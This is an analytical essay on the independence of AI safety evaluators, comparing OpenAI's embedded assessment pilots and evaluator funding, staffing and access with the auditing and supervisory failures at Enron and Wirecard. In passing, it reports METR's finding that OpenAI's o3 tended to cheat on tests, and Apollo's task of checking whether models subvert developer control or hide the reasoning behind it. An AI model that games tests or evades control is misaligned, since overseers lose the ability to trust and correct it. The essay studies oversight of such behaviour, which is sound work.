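Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff work on site for six weeks from early December 2026. OpenAI approves each of them beforehand and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive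 the unredacted report.

In DeAngelo's terms, limits on access make an evaluator less likely to discover a problem, and limits on publication make it less likely to report one. Transluce faces both. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover much of what an embedded evaluator learns. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also serious, because one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators was that models can be dangerous before release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model and will share what it learns about that model with the committee but not with the public.

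Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. So an employee could tell Apollo about a serious problem and Apollo might have to leave it out. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

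Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain one's own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. The right is an improvement on Andersen's position, because Enron's investors had no way of knowing that Andersen had proposed corrections and then dropped them. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least know that something is missing, though they won't know whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

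### Employees without Slack

Critics immediately said that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx's point about employees is the more important one, because evaluators need someone to tell them about documents they don't know to request.

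Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although it called the pilot a first step and plans a deeper assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask for official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The reply has some force, since OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in and a first attempt will usually be narrow. But Altman had promised employee-like access, not a pilot that might lead to it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the White House Accord while retreating from Altman's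 stronger one, and this seems the fairest reading of the terms.

### Twenty per cent each

Evaluators can depend on developers through payment, access, donors who own parts of AI companies, and staff who move between evaluators and developers. Payment is the closest match to Andersen's position, and some leading evaluators avoid it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the small units of text by which developers normally charge for model use. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. These gifts in kind are worth something, but an evaluator can use them only to test the developer's models, so losing them would stop a test without directly threatening anyone's salary.

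An evaluator that did charge developers would soon run into the limits that regulators set for auditors. Suppose it has five clients, each a frontier developer, and they all pay the same:

100 per cent ÷ 5 = 20 per cent of revenue from each

This is above both the European Union's 15 per cent threshold and Britain's 10 per cent limit. The evaluator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15 per cent, and ten to get down to 10 per cent. There may not be ten frontier developers, and some may not want to hire an evaluator.

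Alternatively, the evaluator could find other income. With five equal clients and a limit of 10 per cent each, developers could supply at most half of its revenue:

5 × 10 per cent = 50 per cent

The rest of an evaluator's revenue would have to come from governments, donors or customers in other industries. At the 15 per cent limit, a quarter of its revenue would have to come from these sources. So a revenue limit taken from finance would either rule out specialist evaluators or push them towards donors, who can have interests of their own.

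A revenue limit would also miss an evaluator's dependence on developers for access to their models, much as it would have missed Andersen's dependence on Enron. METR would pass because it receives no revenue from the companies it assesses, but a developer can still decide whether METR sees its next model.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to Andersen's consulting for Enron. Its main task is to help monitor, debug and align training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the work, and it may well make OpenAI's models safer. But if Goodfire later published an assessment of those models, it would partly be assessing its own work.

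### A contract instead of a right

German law gives auditors the right to demand from a company's managers all the explanations and evidence needed for a careful audit. EY had this right at Wirecard and still missed the fraud, but Wirecard could not lawfully have excluded its bank balances from the audit, as an AI company might exclude information from a pilot evaluation.

Most AI evaluators have only the access their contract gives them. OpenAI can turn down a request from Transluce without breaking the law or their agreement. Enron, by contrast, would have had to deceive Andersen, its auditor, to withhold facts about Chewco.

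The fear of not being invited back is much more familiar from auditing. Enron could have replaced Andersen, and a developer can decline to work with an evaluator again. This may be worse for the evaluator than losing a client was for Andersen, which had plenty of other companies to audit. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI cannot make up for it by testing a similar company.

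METR's record suggests that access is concentrated among a few developers. METR lists 15 assessments of particular models or groups of models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and all twelve covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Nine of the twelve included an OpenAI model. The other three assessments covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and involved no company, since anyone can download and run those models. But downloading a model doesn't show an evaluator how the developer trained it or what safeguards the developer uses internally.

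Embedding evaluators in a company reduces this dependence by letting them discover much more, including records that no outside test could produce. But it also gives them more to lose, which increases their dependence, because a team that has spent months learning a company's systems can do little with that knowledge once the company shuts it out. There isn't yet enough experience to say which effect is larger.

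### Donors with shares

Evaluators that developers don't pay need other funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traced where the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, gets its money and staff. He found that many of the organisations grew with funding from charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on risks from AI. As he summarises it, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then fund the organisations that evaluate those companies.

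Andersen's money came from the companies it audited and advised, so its conflict was easy to see and measure. The conflict is less direct when an evaluator's donor owns shares in a developer. A damning report might reduce the value of the shares, and an evaluator that knows this might soften the report without being asked. But the donor may also have given the money out of a sincere fear of AI, and the evaluator might then feel pressure to find danger. Bak-Coleman, who calls claims that AI will destroy humanity "crank", would presumably worry about this too. Shared donors could also lead several evaluators into the same mistake.

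Bak-Coleman's map shows who is connected to whom, but not that a donor ever changed a finding, and he doesn't claim that one did. He argues that the structure matters whatever the individuals intend, because the public has to be able to trust the result. He uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest, in which staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He then asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell.

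Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. These answers are better than he allows, because a person who can no longer profit from a share price has one less reason to protect it. But they don't help a reader who can't check who still owns what, and he later complained that the Forum's standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

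### People who change sides

Auditors often go to work for companies they have audited, and the same happens in AI. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo in 2023 and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to a May 2026 METR report that covered OpenAI. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, now runs Guidelight, an AI standards organisation. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) reports that during METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

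An evaluator who wants a job at a developer is in much the same position as an Andersen auditor who wanted one at Enron. An evaluator who used to work at a developer may have friends there, or shares, or a grudge, but also knows where to look for problems. Few people understand how companies train frontier models, and most of them learned it at those companies. A rule that barred all former employees from evaluation work would make evaluators more independent but much less competent.

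OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are required waits before someone may move from one role to another. A cool-off period addresses the job offer fairly well because it makes the offer less valuable during the assessment. It doesn't address donor money or the prospect of another contract.

### The evaluators' own rules

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent. The conditions include that the company being tested did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted the standard early. Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so the people who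 wrote the standard are largely the people it applies to.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, went further. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and the number later passed 200. They wanted at least five things:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do significant other business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
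- Each developer should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms. Redactions should be limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue even then.
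- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's November terms partly meet the second condition because there are four assessors, but all four work on alignment and safeguards. The terms clearly fail the fifth condition. They fall short of the third because Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, regardless of how the redactions turn out. The ban on other business could matter for consulting firms such as Accenture, which may have other dealings with the developers they evaluate.

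These comparisons weaken OpenAI's statement that there are no standards. AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general, and the letter covers embedded ones. But the letter isn't binding, and no authority checks whether an evaluation that cites AEF-1 complies with it.

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first essay by sending him AEF-1, which he criticized in a second essay. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. METR could therefore truthfully answer no for the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. It could also leave Cunningham's earlier employment at OpenAI out of the checklist for its May report. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

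Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the company being tested but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop the assessment. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Two competing developers have therefore wanted a stake in the same evaluator, a problem Enron's auditors did not face.

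The Forum could easily close most of these gaps, for example by adopting the 48-month period from *PNAS* and adding a question about job offers. Bak-Coleman's evidence on the job talks also counts slightly in METR's favour, because he found it in METR's own published disclosures. AEF-1's general rule requires evaluators to disclose all relevant conflicts, including those the checklist doesn't cover, and METR seems to have followed it, though a reader who looked only at the checklist would still have got the wrong impression.

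His objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator may worry that a developer won't invite it back after a critical report, and Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address this. The letter's rule against retaliation might help in principle, but a developer can always say that it wanted different expertise this year, and an evaluator would struggle to prove otherwise. Disclosure doesn't help much either. Transluce can publish every request that OpenAI refuses, but if OpenAI doesn't invite it back, it will have no refused request to publish.

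### What happened after bad news

If evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access worked the way Andersen's dependence on Enron's fees did, evaluators would keep quiet about unwelcome findings or lose access after publishing them. In the several public cases that test this, evaluators have so far done better than Andersen.

In April 2025, METR said it had had relatively little time to test OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini, and that o3 tended to cheat on tests. It expected that the models could do better with more elicitation, meaning effort by an evaluator to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The complaint evidently did not end METR's relationship with OpenAI. In partnership with the company, METR assessed GPT-5 that August, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max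 in November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and it then became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

In a note on independence at the start of its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. An auditor who let a client's communications staff approve its opinion would be in serious trouble. METR's note doesn't show whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

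METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 was probably the most consequential. It concluded that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's development of models. NPR reported that this raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. The report came out three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It shows that an evaluator with deep access can publish something alarming. It is less clear whether Anthropic minded, since an investor might read the same finding as good news.

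There is some evidence that AI company employees who work with evaluators face pressure. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that conduct considered normal a month earlier had apparently become grounds for dismissal, and that fear among staff would weaken accountability to third parties. They denied leaking to the press. They are not neutral about their own dismissal, and it doesn't follow that OpenAI fired them for helping evaluators. But evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, and the September letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators.

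In the newest case, which is still open, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly in early December 2026 that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during the talks. Nightingale agreed with Apollo, writing that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

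Apollo was to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Examining one part of one model's training might help Apollo assess the first claim, but it could provide very little evidence about the third, which concerns what models did once OpenAI's staff were using them. OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages, so Chen may be right that this was only the start, but Apollo would need much more access in the second stage to reach a conclusion on all four claims.

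Andersen kept its doubts about Enron private, but Apollo complained publicly within three weeks of the announcement, while it still wanted something from OpenAI. OpenAI could widen the access, or it could finish the pilot as planned and choose a different evaluator next time.

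## Can AI supervisors be captured as financial ones were?

OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees because Apollo has no legal right of access. A government could pass a law giving a public supervisor that right. But legal powers are of little use to the public if the supervisor has come to serve the companies it oversees, which is called supervisory capture. In 2019, BaFin had wide powers over the German stock market and used them against Wirecard's critics.

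### What counts as capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railway president not to fight the young federal commission that supervised railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would side with the railways more readily as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

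The most familiar way for companies to influence a supervisor is lobbying, which can include threats. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, tried to stop auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The accounting firms lobbied Congress, some members threatened the SEC's budget, and Levitt settled for a weaker rule a year before Enron collapsed.

The hope of a future job can have the same effect without any threat. Meredith Baker, a member of the US telecommunications regulator, cast important votes for decisions the industry liked, then left in 2011 for a senior post at Comcast, a company the agency regulated. Carpenter and Moss treat cases like this as plausible but unproven capture.

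A supervisor may also depend on a company for information, because nobody else knows enough about the business. People who deal with an industry every day can adopt its views, often without noticing. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. A government may also be so proud of a home-grown company that its supervisors hesitate to harm it. Langenbucher and colleagues note that supervisors are reluctant to block a "rising star" because they could be blamed for destroying it.

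The economist George Stigler and his followers worried mainly about companies that used regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that in recent decades people have worried more about companies persuading supervisors to weaken rules or stop enforcing them, which they call corrosive capture. They also think that capture comes in degrees, and that a partly captured supervisor may still do more good than none.

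In their view, anyone who claims that capture has occurred should do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could refute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the laws a legislature has passed can serve as a statement of the public interest. A motive isn't enough to prove capture, and neither is a benefit, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but they think people see capture far too often.

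### The ban on betting against Wirecard

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit from bad news. Several had bet against Wirecard after noticing that its accounts looked wrong. On 18 February 2019, BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. Less than three weeks earlier, the *Financial Times* had published a detailed article about suspected fraud at the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and *Financial Times* journalists for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

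European law allows a ban like this only when something threatens the market's stability or confidence in it. BaFin argued that swings in Wirecard's share price could damage confidence in other large German companies. Langenbucher and colleagues find this unconvincing. BaFin could have briefly suspended trading, which would have restricted buyers and sellers alike, whereas the ban restricted only investors who thought the price was too high. Some investors may also have assumed that BaFin had private information showing the short sellers were wrong.

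Wirecard helped bring about the ban by inventing an extortion attempt. The details are in FDP, Linke and Grüne's *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss Sondervotum* (2021), a draft dissenting report by three opposition parties in the Bundestag's inquiry. Marsalek told Wirecard's lawyer that Bloomberg was demanding 6 million euros from the company and, if refused, would accept an offer from the *Financial Times* and join in the negative coverage. The lawyer told a senior prosecutor in Munich, who faxed the story to BaFin on 15 February without checking it, along with a warning that short sellers were about to attack. Marie Christine Geilfus, a BaFin official, testified that she did not think BaFin would have issued the ban otherwise.

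Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, could have helped prevent the mistake. Its staff analysed the proposed ban within a few hours on a Friday afternoon and clearly opposed it. But their superiors withheld this opinion after contact with Elisabeth Roegele, who ran securities supervision at BaFin.

The ban harmed investors, whom BaFin was supposed to protect, by slowing the spread of true information. Wirecard had also worked to get the ban, so the decision seems to meet Carpenter and Moss's conditions. But they reserve the word "capture" for consistent or repeated influence, so the rest of BaFin's record matters too.

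BaFin had been listening to Wirecard for years. In 2016 a report published under the name Zatarra accused the company of fraud and money laundering. The BaFin officials who supervised a bank that Wirecard owned heard from its executives that short sellers were behind the allegations, and found this plausible. When Burkhard Ley, Wirecard's finance chief, called to complain about the falling share price, the supervisor Jochem Damberg passed on Ley's suspicion of hedge funds to his colleagues in securities supervision. He did not pass on a critical memo by a Bundesbank official summarising the *Financial Times* articles. Damberg testified that he thought his colleagues already knew about the allegations, which may be true, but he hadn't applied the same reasoning to Ley's complaint.

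### Shares, phone calls and a finance ministry

The trading by BaFin's staff is weaker evidence of capture. BaFin told the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, that a very small proportion of the market abuse staff with access to inside information had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020 (*Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines*, 2020). Superiors had to review each trade, but BaFin did not know which listed companies' shares its employees owned. In January 2021 it reported an employee to prosecutors for suspected insider trading in a product linked to Wirecard.

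An official who owns shares in a company has a reason to dislike its critics. However, some of the officials' trades could have been bets against Wirecard, and there is no sign that Wirecard encouraged them. The trades were a conflict of interest, but not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

ESMA was also worried about BaFin's independence from the finance ministry. BaFin sent the ministry frequent and detailed reports on Wirecard, in some cases before it acted, and acknowledged that this much reporting was unprecedented. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had tried to influence BaFin, but it never received a full list of their phone calls, which weakens this finding. It concluded that BaFin had only partially met its expectations on independence. ESMA did not assess the short-selling ban, which it had approved in February 2019.

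| BaFin's conduct | Did it favour Wirecard over investors? | Did Wirecard bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned short selling | Yes | Largely, with a false story |
| Filed a complaint against short sellers and journalists | Yes | Partly, by blaming them for years |
| Passed on Ley's complaint but not the Bundesbank memo | Yes | Only the complaint |
| Let staff trade Wirecard shares | Unclear | No sign of it |
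| Did not request checks of the 2015 to 2017 accounts until June 2020 | Yes | No direct sign of it |

The Bundestag's inquiry presented its final report in June 2021, three months before an election in which the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor. Its members divided largely along party lines. Matthias Hauer, a Christian Democrat, said that BaFin and the ministry had been "in a deep supervisory sleep for years". Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat like Scholz, emphasised that EY should have noticed the fraud, according to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021). Opposition members blamed both governing parties. In their draft, they held Scholz politically responsible for BaFin's failure and described Chancellor Angela Merkel as naive about Wirecard's lobbying, Euronews (2021) reported.

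Wirecard's lobbyists included the former minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, and Merkel promoted the company on a trip to China in 2019. The three opposition parties think the desire for a German digital champion helped the fraud last. This seems likely, but the evidence connects the lobbying more clearly to Merkel's office than to BaFin's decisions.

### Captured or fooled?

A simpler explanation is that BaFin was gullible. Hans Michelbach, a conservative member of the inquiry, said that Wirecard's lawyer had told a tall story and BaFin had fallen for it. A law firm's update, published by the German shareholders' association SdK (2021), reported his remark. Roegele testified that the prosecutors had implicitly expected BaFin to act on their warning. She said BaFin had discussed only whether to suspend trading or ban short selling, and that doing nothing was never an option.

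The defence has some merit, because a supervisor should normally be able to trust a senior prosecutor. But the story could be true only if journalists at two of the world's most respected financial news organisations were corrupt, and the alternative was that an executive of a company with a dubious reputation was lying. BaFin was also gullible only towards Wirecard. It discounted what short sellers said because they would profit from a lower share price, yet Wirecard's executives had just as much to gain from a higher one.

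Prejudice may explain part of this. In 2016 BaFin wrote to the finance ministry that the people it suspected of manipulating Wirecard's shares were mostly Israeli and British, and might therefore form an "insider ring". The opposition parties see antisemitism and hostility towards the British in this memo. Such prejudice would have made Wirecard's story easier to believe, but it isn't capture, because no company caused it.

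BaFin also lacked a clear mandate to investigate Wirecard's accounts. FREP had to examine them first, with an annual budget of about 6 million euros and only the information the company chose to give. BaFin could take over if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted FREP's work. Lawyers still disagree about whether suspected fraud was enough for BaFin to step in. Langenbucher and colleagues, one of whom sits on BaFin's supervisory board, write that taking over would have been an unprecedented and "courageous" step.

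Roegele pointed out that before BaFin issued the ban, it had asked FREP to examine Wirecard. She said confidentiality rules had prevented BaFin from announcing this, so the public saw only the measure that helped the company. The opposition parties reply that the law did allow an announcement, and that FREP was the wrong body to ask. FREP's president, Edgar Ernst, testified that investigating accounting fraud required forensic expertise and powers that FREP did not have.

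The unclear mandate explains why BaFin was slow to investigate Wirecard, but it does much less to explain why BaFin was quick to pursue Wirecard's critics. BaFin had far broader powers over market abuse than over accounts, including the power to hear witnesses and some rights of search and seizure. It used its powers mainly against short sellers. It was not short of people either, since ESMA judged its resources adequate and its staff highly skilled.

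Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is based on what the industry intended and achieved, so it can't fully distinguish a captured supervisor from an honest one that was fooled. BaFin's motives don't need to be settled under their definition, because Wirecard repeatedly and deliberately turned the regulator against investors.

 

That conclusion does not depend on what BaFin's officials were thinking, but the right remedy does. Rules about employment are needed if officials hope for jobs at a company they supervise. If they instead believe the company's stories, they need colleagues whose job is to check them. The evidence on BaFin points mostly to officials believing what Wirecard told them.

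### Institutes that have to ask

Most government bodies that test AI models have few powers, so companies would gain little by capturing them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, relies on voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, for access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Both bodies therefore depend on developers for access, as METR does, although a government can at least threaten to legislate.

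These institutes also belong to governments that want the industry to grow. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in June 2025, it described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Neither decision shows that a company captured anyone, since governments have their own reasons to want growth. But an official who finds a serious problem in a model may make things harder for colleagues who are promoting its developer.

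Both governments have recruited from developers. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI's predecessor, had also worked at OpenAI. Such recruits may share the industry's outlook, but people who leave a developer to work on safety are often more worried about AI than their former colleagues. Moves from government to developers are a more obvious concern. ESMA recommended cool-off periods for BaFin's supervisory staff, even though it had found no such problem in the Wirecard case. Cool-off periods would make sense for AI institutes too.

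The institutes do have one advantage over BaFin, which relied on other people's accounts of Wirecard's business. Once they have access to a model, they can test it themselves.

### From 90 days to 30

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the federal government 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the White House had shelved a stricter version after companies complained of overregulation. The order also forbids federal agencies from requiring licensing or advance approval for AI products.

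The government asked for a shorter review after the industry objected, which looks like corrosive capture. If the public interest is to find dangerous capabilities before release, a shorter review is probably worse. Thirty days is less than the six weeks that Transluce's staff have for their narrow pilot at OpenAI.

But the objections may not have caused the change. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that several companies had planned to send executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, and that some in the industry had expected a review longer than 30 days. Trump cancelled the ceremony, saying the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Carpenter and Moss also think that deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have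 some say in it. So capture is plausible here, but nobody has shown that it happened.

The length of the review may matter less than the fact that it is voluntary. The version that Trump refused to sign was also voluntary, so a developer could have declined a 90-day review, just as it can decline the 30-day one.

Trump's argument about China resembles Germany's pride in Wirecard, except that it protects a whole industry rather than one company. Developers have encouraged it. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to shield AI companies from state laws it considered burdensome, arguing partly that these laws would help China, and proposed voluntary cooperation with the federal government instead. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal agencies overrode state mortgage laws in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. But competition with China is real, unlike Bloomberg's supposed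 blackmail, so a supervisor can't just dismiss the argument. It can still ask how much of its lead America would lose if review took another 60 days.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The US government's treatment of Anthropic is also hard to explain as simple capture. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

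A government that served every developer would hardly do this. But a government could favour the industry in general while punishing one company, whose competitors might benefit. The dispute also points to a danger that has little to do with industry influence: a supervisor may bend to the government. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the June order gives the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which models qualify for review. He feared that the government could "weaponize" that discretion against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. ESMA's standards require supervisors to be independent of governments as well as companies, and an AI institute inside a ministry starts from a weak position by that measure.

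### Developers who ask for rules

Some developers ask for regulation, and critics see this as the kind of capture Stigler described. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups.

The accusation is plausible because the cost of following a rule often doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large American companies stopped asking for changes to rules on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could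 also explain why the rules survived.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks by pointing to the company's support for exempting smaller firms. Most of the duties in SB 53, a California law that Anthropic backed, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers the concern about start-ups well, but such a law could still burden a well-funded challenger. A company can also gain from a rule that the public needs, so whether the rule is good matters more than Anthropic's motives.

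Developers have also worked hard to oppose rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. Carpenter and Moss would expect this, because companies can agree more easily on having fewer rules, which saves them all money, than on barriers that help some and hurt others.

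OpenAI has argued for both stricter and looser regulation of AI. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. A month later, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. When Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out federal licensing, OpenAI called the policy an important step.

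## Why do several watchdogs miss the same thing?

Extra watchdogs add much protection only if they make different mistakes. Having several seems sensible because any one of them may depend on the company, serve its interests or believe its lies. Yet Enron and Wirecard both had several, and both frauds still lasted for years. Correlated failure means that several watchdogs miss the same problem more often than they would if their errors were independent. It can happen because they share a source of error or because the problem is hard for everybody.

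### A shared source of error

Suppose that four watchdogs check a company and that each misses 20 per cent of problems. If their errors are independent, one watchdog's miss tells us nothing about whether the others will miss the same problem, so we can multiply:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

All four would miss only 0.16 per cent of problems, an excellent result for four rather mediocre watchdogs.

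Now suppose that a quarter of each watchdog's misses come from one shared cause, such as a forged letter that all four rely on. If the letter fools one of them, it fools them all. It accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 15 remain independent:

(0.25 × 0.2) + 0.15⁴ = 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505

About 5 per cent of problems would now get past all four watchdogs, more than thirty times as many as before. Nearly all of these would be missed because of the letter, so adding a fifth watchdog who also relied on it would lower the figure only from 5.05 to 5.01 per cent.

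Engineers call this the beta-factor approximation and use it for backup equipment such as pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in a handbook on nuclear plant risk. The model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group, so it leaves out causes that would fool only two or three of the four. The NRC's own models use a more detailed method, but the handbook says the simpler one may still help when information is limited. That is the case for watchdogs. The quarter in this example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for auditors or AI evaluators.

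### Problems that are hard for everybody

Watchdogs that share nothing can still miss the same problem if it is hard for all of them to spot. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the reasoning for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers who need very reliable software, for example to control an aircraft, can have several teams write the same program separately and let a computer take the majority answer. They hope the teams will make different mistakes, but some inputs confuse most programmers, and any two teams will tend to get those inputs wrong even if they have never met.

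The same reasoning applies to two checkers picked at random from the same profession:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across problems

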